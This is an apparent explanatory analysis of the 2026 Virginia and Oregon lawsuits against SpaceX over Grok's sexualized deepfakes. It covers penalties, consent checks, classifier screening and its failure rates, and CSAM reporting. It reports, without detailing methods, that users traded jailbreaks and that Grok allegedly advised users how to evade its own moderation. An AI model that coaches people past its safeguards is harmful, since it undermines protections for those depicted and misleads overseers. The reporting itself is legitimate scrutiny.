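Disgorgement could involve much more money, though the amount would be hard to calculate. According to Claims Journal, Virginia alleges that when Grok began telling users in January that image generation was for paying subscribers, the change let the company profit from the images without stopping them. The paywall also created income that the state can try to trace. But a subscription to X pays for many things, and most subscribers may never have altered a photograph of a person. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri,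 2026) describes Oregon's request as covering any profits from the tool, which sounds broader than gains tied to violations. If Grok Imagine cost more to run than it earned, SpaceX could argue that there were no profits.

### How the unit changes the penalty

The maximum penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a court in each state finds that SpaceX willfully made 10 misleading statements, that these misled 100,000 of the state's residents, and that Grok made 20,000 nonconsensual sexualized images of people there.

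| If one violation is | Number of violations | Virginia maximum | Oregon maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading statement | 10 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| One misled consumer | 100,000 | $250 million | $2.5 billion |
| One image | 20,000 | $50 million | $500 million |

SpaceX's conduct is the same in every row, but each state's largest total is 10,000 times its smallest. If the court counted each statement once for every consumer it misled, there would be a million violations, and the maximum would be $2.5 billion in Virginia and $25 billion in Oregon.

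Oregon wants each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic to count separately, according to Popular AI. That is closest to the first row, so Oregon, which has the higher cap, has proposed a way of counting that could produce a fairly small number. But the wording is open to interpretation. If X publishes one false sentence in a policy and a million people read it, Oregon might count that as one misrepresentation or a million.

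Virginia does not appear to have proposed a unit for counting violations. *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026) reports that the state will present the number at trial.

Courts elsewhere have accepted large counts of violations. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted the deceptive communications the company had circulated, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. That decision doesn't bind judges in Virginia or Oregon, but it shows that a court can find many violations in a few misleading messages by counting each copy.

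Counting images would suit the states' claims least well, because a fabricated picture may be evidence that a promise was false but is not itself a promise. Counting them would also make Harper's objection to the bikini pictures much more important, since each disputed picture would carry a penalty. The other two units don't require a judge to sort the pictures one by one.

Both caps apply only to willful violations. In Oregon, a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct broke the law, so the state does not have to prove that anyone at SpaceX intended to deceive. In Virginia, continuing the conduct after the attorney general has sent formal notice of a violation can serve as initial evidence of willfulness. A judge can set a penalty well below the maximum.

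If the courts count only a few statements, the penalties will be trivial for a company of SpaceX's size, and the injunctions will matter far more. Popular AI points out that the wording of the injunctions would determine what SpaceX has to change and how freely its engineers could choose a fix. An order that restricted the images themselves would also have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Whether Grok would have to check consent

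Virginia says that Grok should have asked whether a user had the consent of the person in the picture. Reclaim the Net infers that SpaceX would then have to check every image and every user's identity. That would seriously harm privacy, especially on a network where many people use pseudonyms, but it doesn't follow from what Virginia says, because asking a question is much less demanding than verifying the answer. SpaceX could also refuse the riskiest edits without asking anything.

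| Measure | What happens when a user asks Grok to undress someone | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user has to state that the person agreed | The user can lie | Very low: a record of the answer |
| Refusing | Grok declines, whatever the user says | It also blocks people who did consent | Low: software examines a photograph that Grok already has |
| Verifying | SpaceX confirms who is in the picture and that this person agreed | It is slow, expensive and easy to get wrong | High: identity documents, face scans or contact with the person pictured |

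Asking is easy, but it would not stop many determined abusers. A man who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend will tick the box anyway. The question might still deter people who treat the tool as a joke, and a false answer would help SpaceX or a prosecutor show that the user knew what he was doing.

But asking about consent is useful only if Grok acts on the answer. In February 2026, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized pictures of people after users had told it that those people had not consented, according to Claims Journal. Nobody had to check an identity document in those cases, because the users had already said there was no consent. This is strong evidence against the claim that SpaceX could not have taken consent into account without surveillance.

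Refusing certain edits would prevent more harm than asking. Grok would need to check whether a photograph seems to show a real person and whether the edit would undress or sexualize that person, but it would not need to identify them. Some innocent requests would be refused as a result. SpaceX has already accepted this approach in principle, since X promised in January to block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

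Verification is the only one of these measures that fits Reclaim the Net's description, but checking the user's identity would not show whether the person in the photograph had agreed. SpaceX would have to identify and contact that person, or at least match their face to a scan they had provided, and repeat this for everyone in a group photograph. Some of these checks would create legal problems of their own. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces.

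SpaceX would need verification mainly if it wanted to offer sexual edits of real adults who had consented, and it could avoid the problem by refusing such edits for everyone. American law already requires producers of sexually explicit films to inspect performers' identity documents and keep records of their ages, so some checking would not be new in that business.

X could also let users decide in advance whether Grok may edit what they post, as the attorneys general asked in January. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists that request separately from the demand that Grok stop producing intimate images, and the two measures would work best together. An account setting would let a woman choose without revealing her identity, but it would not protect her if someone else posted her photograph, or if a stranger saved it and uploaded it to Grok's separate app.

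Reclaim the Net's warning would be stronger if a judge ordered SpaceX to guarantee that every person in an edited picture had consented. A tick box could not satisfy that order, so SpaceX would have to either verify consent or refuse all edits of people, including harmless ones. The orders Popular AI describes do not mention identity checks. A judge who wanted to rule out such checks could specify the sexual edits Grok must refuse and say that SpaceX does not have to identify anyone to comply.

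## SpaceX's account of its safeguards

How much such an order would change depends on what Grok already refuses. SpaceX described its safeguards in a statement that X's Safety account posted on 23 November 2026, the day the states sued. A spokesperson also emailed it to Newsweek, where Silverman printed it at length. Apart from what the company says about the people who misused Grok, it makes four claims:

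- X and Grok have no place for sexual content involving minors, or for explicit images of real people made without their consent;
- SpaceX "acted promptly" to tighten Grok Imagine's protections after people misused it early in 2026;
- classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards;
- SpaceX keeps testing and adjusting these protections.

Reuters noted that the company didn't directly address the lawsuits, according to Claims Journal. The phrase "acted promptly" suggests that SpaceX rejects the charge of neglecting users' safety, but the company did not say that it had told consumers the truth, or dispute Virginia's claim that it had removed safeguards. Popular AI reports that when WIRED asked for more, SpaceX referred it to the same post. The Record also asked and received no immediate reply.

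SpaceX has issued a plain denial of Jess Asato's claim in Britain, arguing that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. This argument about privacy law does not depend on whether Grok has filters. If the Richmond and Portland cases survive the early motions, the company will have to be more specific, because a defendant must then answer each allegation.

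### The ban and the word "explicit"

Neither state disputes that SpaceX's rules forbid this material, and both cite the rules as promises the company broke. A ban gives X grounds to close an account, but it does not stop a model from producing a picture. Virginia also alleges that Grok's standing instructions undercut the ban because they "imposed minimal restrictions on sexual content", as OPB quotes the complaint.

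For adults, the November statement covers only "explicit" images, which is narrower than X's 14 January promise about revealing clothing. In January, X also claimed zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content", according to The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images*. A woman could reasonably call a stranger's bikini edit of her photograph unwanted sexual content.

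| Grok's edit of a real photograph | X in January | SpaceX in November | The states' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nude of an adult who did not consent | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same adult in an ordinary bikini | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A clothed child in a sexual pose | Covered | Forbidden, but perhaps not something the filters aim to block | Covered |

The last row depends on a small difference in wording within the November statement. SpaceX condemns all "sexual content involving minors", but says only that it designed its protections to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people". The company may have meant the same thing by both phrases.

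The two sides are therefore partly addressing different claims. If Virginia presents a bikini picture that Grok made this autumn, it may contradict the January promise but not the November statement. If SpaceX proves that Grok now refuses every request for a nude, it will have answered the claim about intimate imagery but not the one about revealing clothing. SpaceX did not withdraw the January promise in November, so X's users had reason to think it still applied.

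### Whether SpaceX acted promptly

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | xAI introduces Spicy mode |
| 15 August 2025 | Fifteen groups ask officials to investigate Grok Imagine |
| December 2025 | Image editing reaches all Grok users, and the surge begins late in the month |
| 3 January 2026 | X's Safety account responds to the outcry and announces no change to Grok |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits image generation to paying users |
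| 14 January 2026 | X announces its restrictions on revealing clothing |

X's first official response came after nearly a week of complaints. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the Safety account threatened users who prompted Grok to make illegal content and did not apologize for how Grok worked. Lawfare wrote that real guardrails arrived "a full two weeks after the controversy began". Dupré also says it took weeks to get the situation under control, and that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth.

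SpaceX did not need to rebuild its moderation system to stop the damage. On 8 January it cut off everyone who wasn't paying, and it could have switched off edits to photographs of people just as quickly while its engineers worked on filters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate averages about 270,000 sexualized images a day, so the five days between X's first response and the paywall would account for roughly 1.4 million of them. Two weeks is still a short time to rebuild a moderation system, and the surge began over the holidays, so SpaceX could fairly say that many companies would have taken longer.

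The paywall was a weak safeguard because it did not change which pictures Grok would make for a subscriber. It did reduce the number of people who could ask for an image, and it probably made abusers easier to trace, since they had to pay. On the public record, X first announced a limit on the content of the pictures on 14 January.

Part of that limit applied only "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal. Altered bikini pictures of adults are usually legal in Virginia and Oregon, so that part may have had little effect in either state. People there would have had to rely on the separate rule against edits by the Grok account.

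SpaceX also dates the misuse to "earlier this year", which leaves out December and the warnings before it. The Consumer Federation of America said in its *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) that it had led the August 2025 request for an investigation after an xAI employee said that Grok Imagine could "do nudity" and make realistic videos of people. The tool was then part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs. The August warning is good evidence that the company knew the general danger, but weaker evidence that anyone foresaw strangers altering each other's photographs in public replies, because X had not yet offered that.

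SpaceX's best evidence comes from X, where AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) recorded a sharp drop in mid-January in the Grok account's pictures of people in minimal attire. The nonprofit took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January, so the company had probably begun to tighten Grok's safeguards before it announced anything. The tightening was late but substantial on X, and the paywall alone is unlikely to explain the drop unless subscribers asked for very different pictures from other users.

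### How screening works and how it fails

A classifier scores each prompt or picture for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the company sets. Checking the prompt takes little compute and stops a bad request before the model generates anything, but a short instruction can be ambiguous. Checking the finished picture can catch a nude that came from an innocent request, but this is difficult too, because the classifier has to judge from the image whether the person is real, is an adult and is too exposed.

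Each check can miss a forbidden image (a false negative) or block a lawful one (a false positive). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more lawful images.

Suppose people make a million requests a day, 10,000 of which are abusive. Suppose also that each check catches 90 percent of the abusive requests that reach it and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the lawful ones.

| | Abusive requests | Lawful requests |
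|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked at the prompt | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Blocked after generation | 900 | 9,801 |
| Delivered | 100 | 970,299 |

The two checks together stop 99 percent of the abuse, but 100 abusive pictures still get through every day. They also block nearly 20,000 lawful requests, about twice the number of abusive requests they stop. Real filters would probably do worse, because a request that gets past one check often gets past the other.

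The example also partly supports SpaceX's complaint about determined abusers. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, someone who tries 50 times has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one picture. An occasional failure is therefore poor evidence that a company has no safeguards. But many of the requests in the winter surge were plain public replies to a woman's photograph, and those users do not appear to have been trying to get around any safeguard.

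SpaceX says its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after", but it gave no error rates and did not list the categories it blocks. Filters could check every prompt and image and still miss half of what they should catch. A classifier that looks for explicit images will pass a bikini picture even when it works as designed.

SpaceX also did not say when the two checks began. If both were running in December, they let through the sexualized images of apparent children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found. If SpaceX added one of them later, that fits Oregon's allegation that Grok lacked adequate filters on prompts and finished images when people first used it. The states could ask for the dates in discovery.

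Spicy mode makes screening harder. Under Musk's stated rule, Grok could show partial nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. A filter that enforces this rule must distinguish an invented woman from a photographed one, and a 19-year-old from a 16-year-old. A system that refuses all nudity avoids most of those judgments. Virginia argues that most major AI developers chose to refuse all nudity for this reason, according to OPB. The law did not require SpaceX to do the same, but allowing nudity meant that it needed more accurate filters.

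### Tests of Grok after the restrictions

The improvement AI Forensics measured was limited to the Grok account on X. Working with WIRED, the nonprofit found that Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine images and videos of people it suspected were minors, and it reported the material to French regulators.

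These results weaken SpaceX's claim that it promptly tightened Grok Imagine, because the same family of tools produced explicit pictures several days after the announcement. However, some of those pictures may not have shown real people, and Musk's rule allowed nudity of invented adults. The results don't contradict X's promise about the Grok account.

Of the tests, the one Reuters ran in February bears most directly on the claim about prompts, because users wrote that the subjects had not consented and Grok ignored these warnings. If a filter read every prompt, it either failed to recognize the warnings or had no instruction to act on them. Claims Journal reports that xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions about sexualized material.

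Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state sued. Besides the inconsistent moderation and the picture with larger muscles, they say they found that Grok advised users on how to get around its own moderation. SpaceX blames people for "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", but that explanation is much less convincing if Grok was helping them.

Inconsistent results are some evidence for both sides. Grok refused some of the requests, so it must have had working safeguards, which supports SpaceX's account. But Virginia alleges that the company misrepresented how well it enforced those safeguards, so the state needs to show that enforcement was unreliable. According to The Record, both states allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual intimate images, although Musk has assured the public and regulators that it cannot. Musk's assurance is easier to disprove than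 SpaceX's November statement. SpaceX said only that it designed the protections to refuse any such request, which could be true even if they sometimes fail.

None of these tests shows how often Grok fails in ordinary use. The testers were looking for failures, and all but Virginia's investigators tested Grok months ago, so SpaceX has had time to adjust it since.

"We keep testing and adjusting those protections as these abusers change tactics", SpaceX wrote in November, but it published no results and named no outside tester. Virginia alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and that the companies failed to fix the weaknesses promptly. If SpaceX has good records, it could answer that allegation better than any other in the two cases. A log of when staff learned of each jailbreak and when they blocked it would be strong evidence, and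 only SpaceX could produce one.

### Testing before release and Spicy mode

The November statement also leaves out what SpaceX did before it released the tool, so it does not address Oregon's complaint about red-teaming and independent evaluations. SpaceX describes tightening its protections after people found ways to misuse the tool, which is compatible with having done very little beforehand. When the scandal broke, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, also called for rigorous testing before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

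SpaceX could offer one good excuse for not testing whether Grok would produce CSAM: producing it is a crime in the United States, and the law has no clear exception for testers. But that excuse doesn't cover images of adults. Employees could have uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress them, and a few hours of this would probably have exposed what X's users found in December.

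Devin Kim, an insider who is suing xAI and SpaceX in California for whistleblower retaliation, may be able to say what testing took place. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which dates from June, five months before the two states sued, alleges that xAI failed to prioritize safety, particularly with Grok. A plaintiff's allegation in an employment dispute adds little by itself, but Kim's testimony could matter to Oregon's claim about the design.

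The states say that SpaceX left out protections because it was selling Grok's permissiveness. According to The Record, Virginia alleges that while other chatbot companies were growing worried about sexual deepfakes, Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart and make money. Its evidence includes xAI's marketing of Grok as a chatbot with a "rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Insurance Journal likewise wrote that xAI had positioned Grok as more permissive than its main rivals.

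The slogans are weak evidence of the worst allegation, because a company can promise a cheeky chatbot without expecting it to undress children. Virginia, however, treats the "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew Grok could do that. Spicy mode is better evidence because it specifically concerned sexual images, but many adults want lawful erotic pictures of people who do not exist, and SpaceX was free to sell them. To prove that weak safeguards were "a feature", as both attorneys general put it, the states need to connect the decision to allow adult content with the failure to protect real people. The public record contains no evidence as direct as an internal message in which someone rejected a filter because it would slow Grok's growth.

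### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX has been more open about these risks in its securities filings. In April 2026, The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* described a filing in which the company said regulators' inquiries could lead to lawsuits, liability and loss of access to some markets, which had happened before. When SpaceX later filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market, it named Spicy mode as a source of regulatory and reputational risk, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*.

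The states could ask why investors received a warning about Spicy mode while X's users received assurances. SpaceX has two reasonable answers. Securities law pushes companies to list anything that might go wrong, and SpaceX (2026) cautions in its latest quarterly report that discussing a risk does not mean it has occurred. The filings are also public, which makes it harder to say that the company hid the danger. This answer is weak for ordinary users, since hardly any of them read a prospectus before posting a photograph. The warnings came months after the winter surge, so they reveal little about what the company knew in December.

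The October disclosure that Stanciuc mentioned is more specific. Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general sent the companies a notice on 19 October, warning of a possible lawsuit over their statements about Grok's capabilities and the limits of its safeguards. SpaceX disclosed the notice in its report for the quarter ending 30 September. SpaceX therefore had about five weeks before Virginia sued to correct its public statements or make Grok match them.

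The date could affect the penalties, though the disclosure is not an admission that Virginia was right. Continuing a violation after formal notice can count as evidence of willfulness. If the October letter met the statute's requirements and the investigators ran their tests after SpaceX received it, the failures they found would help the state show that SpaceX kept making claims about its safeguards that it had reason to doubt.

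## SpaceX's account of its action against users

SpaceX also said in its November statement that the people who used Grok to make the images deliberately broke its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards. According to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), the company said it acts against their accounts and notifies law enforcement. Dupré quotes SpaceX as saying that anyone who tries to make this material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law".

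These measures suit sexual images of children better than the other images in the states' cases. Companies must legally report child sexual abuse material, but editing a photo to show an adult in a bikini is usually not a crime that SpaceX could report. SpaceX can remove the picture and close the user's account, but it cannot expect a prosecution.

### Rules and suspended accounts

xAI's rules forbid more than the criminal law does. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a list of banned uses that includes sexualizing children and "undressing or nudifying real persons". The list also bans altering a real person's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context, which could cover many bikini edits.

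Musk's public warning in January was narrower. He wrote that anyone who used Grok to make "illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026). A user who read only that post could have concluded that using Grok to put a stranger in a bikini carried no risk.

xAI gave its main enforcement figures in a lawsuit that it filed against a user on 14 July 2026. It said that it had suspended 52,222 accounts so far that year and made 73,604 reports of suspected CSAM, which had led to at least 244 arrests, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*.

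The number of suspensions is hard to judge without knowing how many users broke the rules. xAI caught most of them if the total was 60,000, but missed about 95 percent if it was a million. xAI also did not say how many of the suspended users had sexualized children, undressed adults or done something else. Suspended users can also come back. xAI alleges that the man it sued had several accounts, and The Next Web reports that he allegedly used false identities.

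There was about one arrest for every 300 reports. That is not necessarily a poor result, because several reports can concern the same person, many users live outside the United States and investigations take months. Techdirt also mentions arrests of people accused of making CSAM with Grok, some of which followed reports from X, so the company is not the only source for the claim that reporting leads to arrests.

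### How a report reaches the police

US companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that has run the CyberTipline since 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A report that leads to an arrest usually goes through these steps:

1. The company learns of suspected CSAM from its software, an employee or a complaint, and files a report.
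2. NCMEC reviews the report and tries to work out where the suspect or the child is.
3. NCMEC passes it to the police agency responsible for that place, often a state task force on internet crimes against children.
4. Investigators use a subpoena or a warrant to get the account holder's details from the company and the internet provider.
5. If they can identify a suspect, they may search that person's devices and make an arrest.

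Federal law requires a company to report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it, but does not require the company to look for it. In an April 2025 letter to X Corp., U.S. senators pointed out that a company that knowingly and willfully fails to report could face a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

The law is much looser about what a report must contain. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted NCMEC as saying there are "no legal requirements" on this point. A company can therefore meet its duty with a report that is almost useless to the police.

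Reports are most often unusable because they lack information about the user. NCMEC may not know which agency should get the report if it doesn't include a location, and investigators may be unable to trace an anonymous account to a household without an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Other unusable reports are duplicates or have nothing to do with children. Police may also need a warrant to open an attached file if nobody at the company has looked at it, as the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021).

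### Where the figures come from

The states' complaints cite more than 135,000 reports by xAI, over 90 percent of which were initially not actionable, meaning that police could not use them. NCMEC gave both figures to Grassley in March 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarizes them. Because the figures are for the calendar year 2025, they cover little of the surge of images on X, which began in the last days of December.

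According to the committee, xAI's reports were initially missing user information, and NCMEC met xAI's staff about this in 2025 but eventually had to take the problem to X Corp. xAI then resubmitted all its past reports with more details, including locations. Dupré's description of xAI as almost always leaving out key information was accurate for most of 2025 but out of date by November 2026.

xAI describes the episode more favorably. Wifredo Fernández (2026), its head of government affairs for the Americas, told Grassley that NCMEC had raised the problem in late 2025 and that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting". By 10 January 2026, he wrote, it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. It is hard to see why NCMEC would have gone to X Corp. if xAI had fixed the problem promptly. The delay may have had a cost too, because internet providers often delete the records that link an IP address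 to a customer after some months.

The complaints also say that xAI and X Corp. together made 220,234 reports in January 2026, 88 percent more than the 116,850 they had made the month before. These are monthly totals for two companies, so they are not comparable with xAI's annual figure.

| Reports | Who made them | Period | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 135,000 | xAI | All of 2025 | NCMEC and xAI |
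| 116,850 | xAI and X Corp. | December 2025 | The states |
| 220,234 | xAI and X Corp. | January 2026 | The states |
| More than 127,000 | xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | xAI, to Congress |
| 73,604 | xAI | 1 January to mid-July 2026 | xAI, to a Texas court |

The last two rows conflict, because a running total should not fall from 127,000 in April to 73,604 in July. The April figure may include old reports that xAI resubmitted in January, or the July figure may leave out some kinds of report. xAI does not appear to have explained the difference, and until it does, neither number is strong evidence of how much it reports.

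Even with xAI's higher figure, X Corp. must have filed at least about 93,000 of the January reports. Many of those may concern uploads to X that did not involve Grok.

### Why the number of reports rose

The number of reports depends on how much abuse occurs, how much of it the company finds and how the company counts it. Suppose there were 200,000 incidents in December and the two companies reported half of them, or 100,000. An 88 percent increase, to 188,000 reports, could mean that incidents rose to 376,000 and the companies still reported half, or that incidents stayed at 200,000 and the companies reported 94 percent.

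Both explanations probably apply to January. Grok was making sexualized images of apparent children on X in the first week of the month, so there was more to report. Fernández says that xAI invested in detection and monitors public conversations with Grok, though he does not say when that monitoring began. If NCMEC counted resubmitted reports as new, they account for part of the increase.

Other companies' experience gives reason to be cautious about large totals. Meta told Grassley that its figures are high because it invests in detection, not because the problem is worse on its apps. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that never looked for CSAM would report very little. Amazon made about 1.1 million reports in 2025, but human reviewers later found that 99.6 percent were false alarms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields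 Child Safety Results* (2026).

If Grok refuses a request for AI-generated CSAM and xAI reports the user to NCMEC, the number of reports rises even though the safeguard worked and Grok made no image. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports from all companies about users who tried to make AI-generated CSAM by uploading a file and typing a prompt, but only about 7,000 about users who had generated or possessed it. To use the January increase as evidence of what Grok produced, the states would need to separate refused requests, ordinary uploads and finished images.

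### The report about Jane Doe 4

The class action on behalf of minors alleges that xAI failed to report abuse properly. The plaintiffs expanded the case in July 2026. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes the complaint of one new plaintiff, Jane Doe 4, a woman in her 20s from Wyoming. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a single photograph taken when she was about 11.

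She says that xAI sent NCMEC only one report about her, in February 2026, after her stepfather had made an especially violent request. The report allegedly contained the original photograph but none of the images Grok had made. She also says that xAI did not share his IP address, though officials asked for it several times. Police eventually found him anyway. According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of shielding abusers by obstructing investigations.

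xAI did not respond when NPR asked about the case, and NCMEC declined to comment. The closest thing to a reply is Fernández's letter, which predates the allegation. He told Grassley that every report xAI had submitted in 2026 contained the fuller set of data, and that xAI had added IP addresses. If Jane Doe 4 is right about the February report, that statement was wrong at least once. NCMEC's update to Grassley in August was also more cautious than Fernández, since the committee's summary says that "the majority of reports" now include a location.

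xAI may have a defense about the later requests. Fernández says that it helps the police "pursuant to appropriate legal process", and a company can have good legal reasons to refuse a request that comes without a subpoena or a warrant. If the officers did have one, a refusal would be much harder to defend. The stepfather died two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so no criminal trial will establish what happened. NCMEC's copy of the report and xAI's correspondence with the police could settle most of it in the civil case.

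A company has to report the material only once it knows about it, so xAI may not have broken any reporting law by leaving out thousands of images it never detected. But those images would be strong evidence that its safeguards repeatedly failed on a photograph of a child.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

A week after the plaintiffs expanded their case, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him and three other men earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web describes the lawsuit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output.

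xAI alleges that the man uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and had Grok turn them into sexually explicit images without the subjects' knowledge or consent. It says he used "misleading prompts" to get past its safeguards. Its legal claim is that he broke a contract, consisting of its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI wants the following:

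- damages, in an amount for the court to decide;
- a permanent injunction that bars him from Grok;
- a declaration that he violated the terms.

xAI also relies on an indemnification clause, under which users agree to cover its losses and legal costs from their use of Grok. Techdirt says the company wants the man to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims might bring against it. Few individuals could afford that. Texas courts are also reluctant to make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so explicitly and conspicuously, which could be a problem if a victim proved that xAI's own carelessness contributed to her injury.

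The contract claim may also be weak if the man signed up through screens like those in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, where the judge declined to enforce Grok's terms. He could argue that he never agreed to them, although that California ruling does not bind the Texas court.

The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

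xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). But to win its lawsuit, xAI has to say that Grok turned ordinary photographs into illegal images despite its safeguards. Whatever the outcome, Virginia and Oregon could quote that as xAI's own account of how those safeguards performed.

xAI has not used its terms only against alleged abusers. In its dispute with Ashley St. Clair over where she can sue, it sought $75,000 from her, CNN reported, although she says that Grok made sexual deepfakes of her even after she told it that she did not consent. That makes the terms look less like a system for protecting people in photographs.

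### Guilty users and the company's promises

SpaceX has good reason to blame people who made sexual images of children. Its description fits users who joined the winter's bikini trend less well, because many of them asked for the images openly and may never have read the terms.

SpaceX could still be at fault even if every user acted deliberately. Arresting users does not show that earlier assurances about Grok's safeguards were true, and Virginia alleges that such assurances misled consumers (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). It also does not show that Grok had adequate safeguards when SpaceX released it, which Oregon disputes.

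Punishing users also comes too late for the person in the picture, because suspending an account does not recover copies that other people have saved. The enforcement figures do not show how often Grok refused requests for such pictures.

The figures could even hurt SpaceX by showing what it knew. By 10 January, xAI had sent or resent reports on more than 28,000 users, mostly for conduct in 2025. Some of those users may only have uploaded existing CSAM, but xAI plainly knew before the winter surge that many people were trying to use its products to exploit children. The states can ask why it then gave everyone an image editor without better protections.

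### Evidence in SpaceX's favor

The enforcement record still counts against part of the states' case. X's promise of "zero tolerance" toward child sexual exploitation can mean that Grok will never make sexual images of children, or that the company will punish people who try to make them. Suspensions, reports and arrests are good evidence that SpaceX took the second meaning seriously. The attorneys general themselves had asked xAI in January to act against the users responsible.

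The best evidence comes from NCMEC, an earlier critic of xAI. In August, NCMEC told Grassley that xAI's reports had improved. They now include names, email addresses, login IP addresses and the prompts users typed to request images. A prompt can help investigators show that a user meant to sexualize a particular child.

The committee credits Grassley's investigation for these changes, but xAI deserves more credit for at least one of them. If Fernández's dates are right, xAI had finished resubmitting its old reports almost two months before Grassley first wrote to NCMEC in March, and ten months before Virginia and Oregon sued. A judge who found that SpaceX had misled consumers could reasonably consider the early resubmission when setting a penalty.
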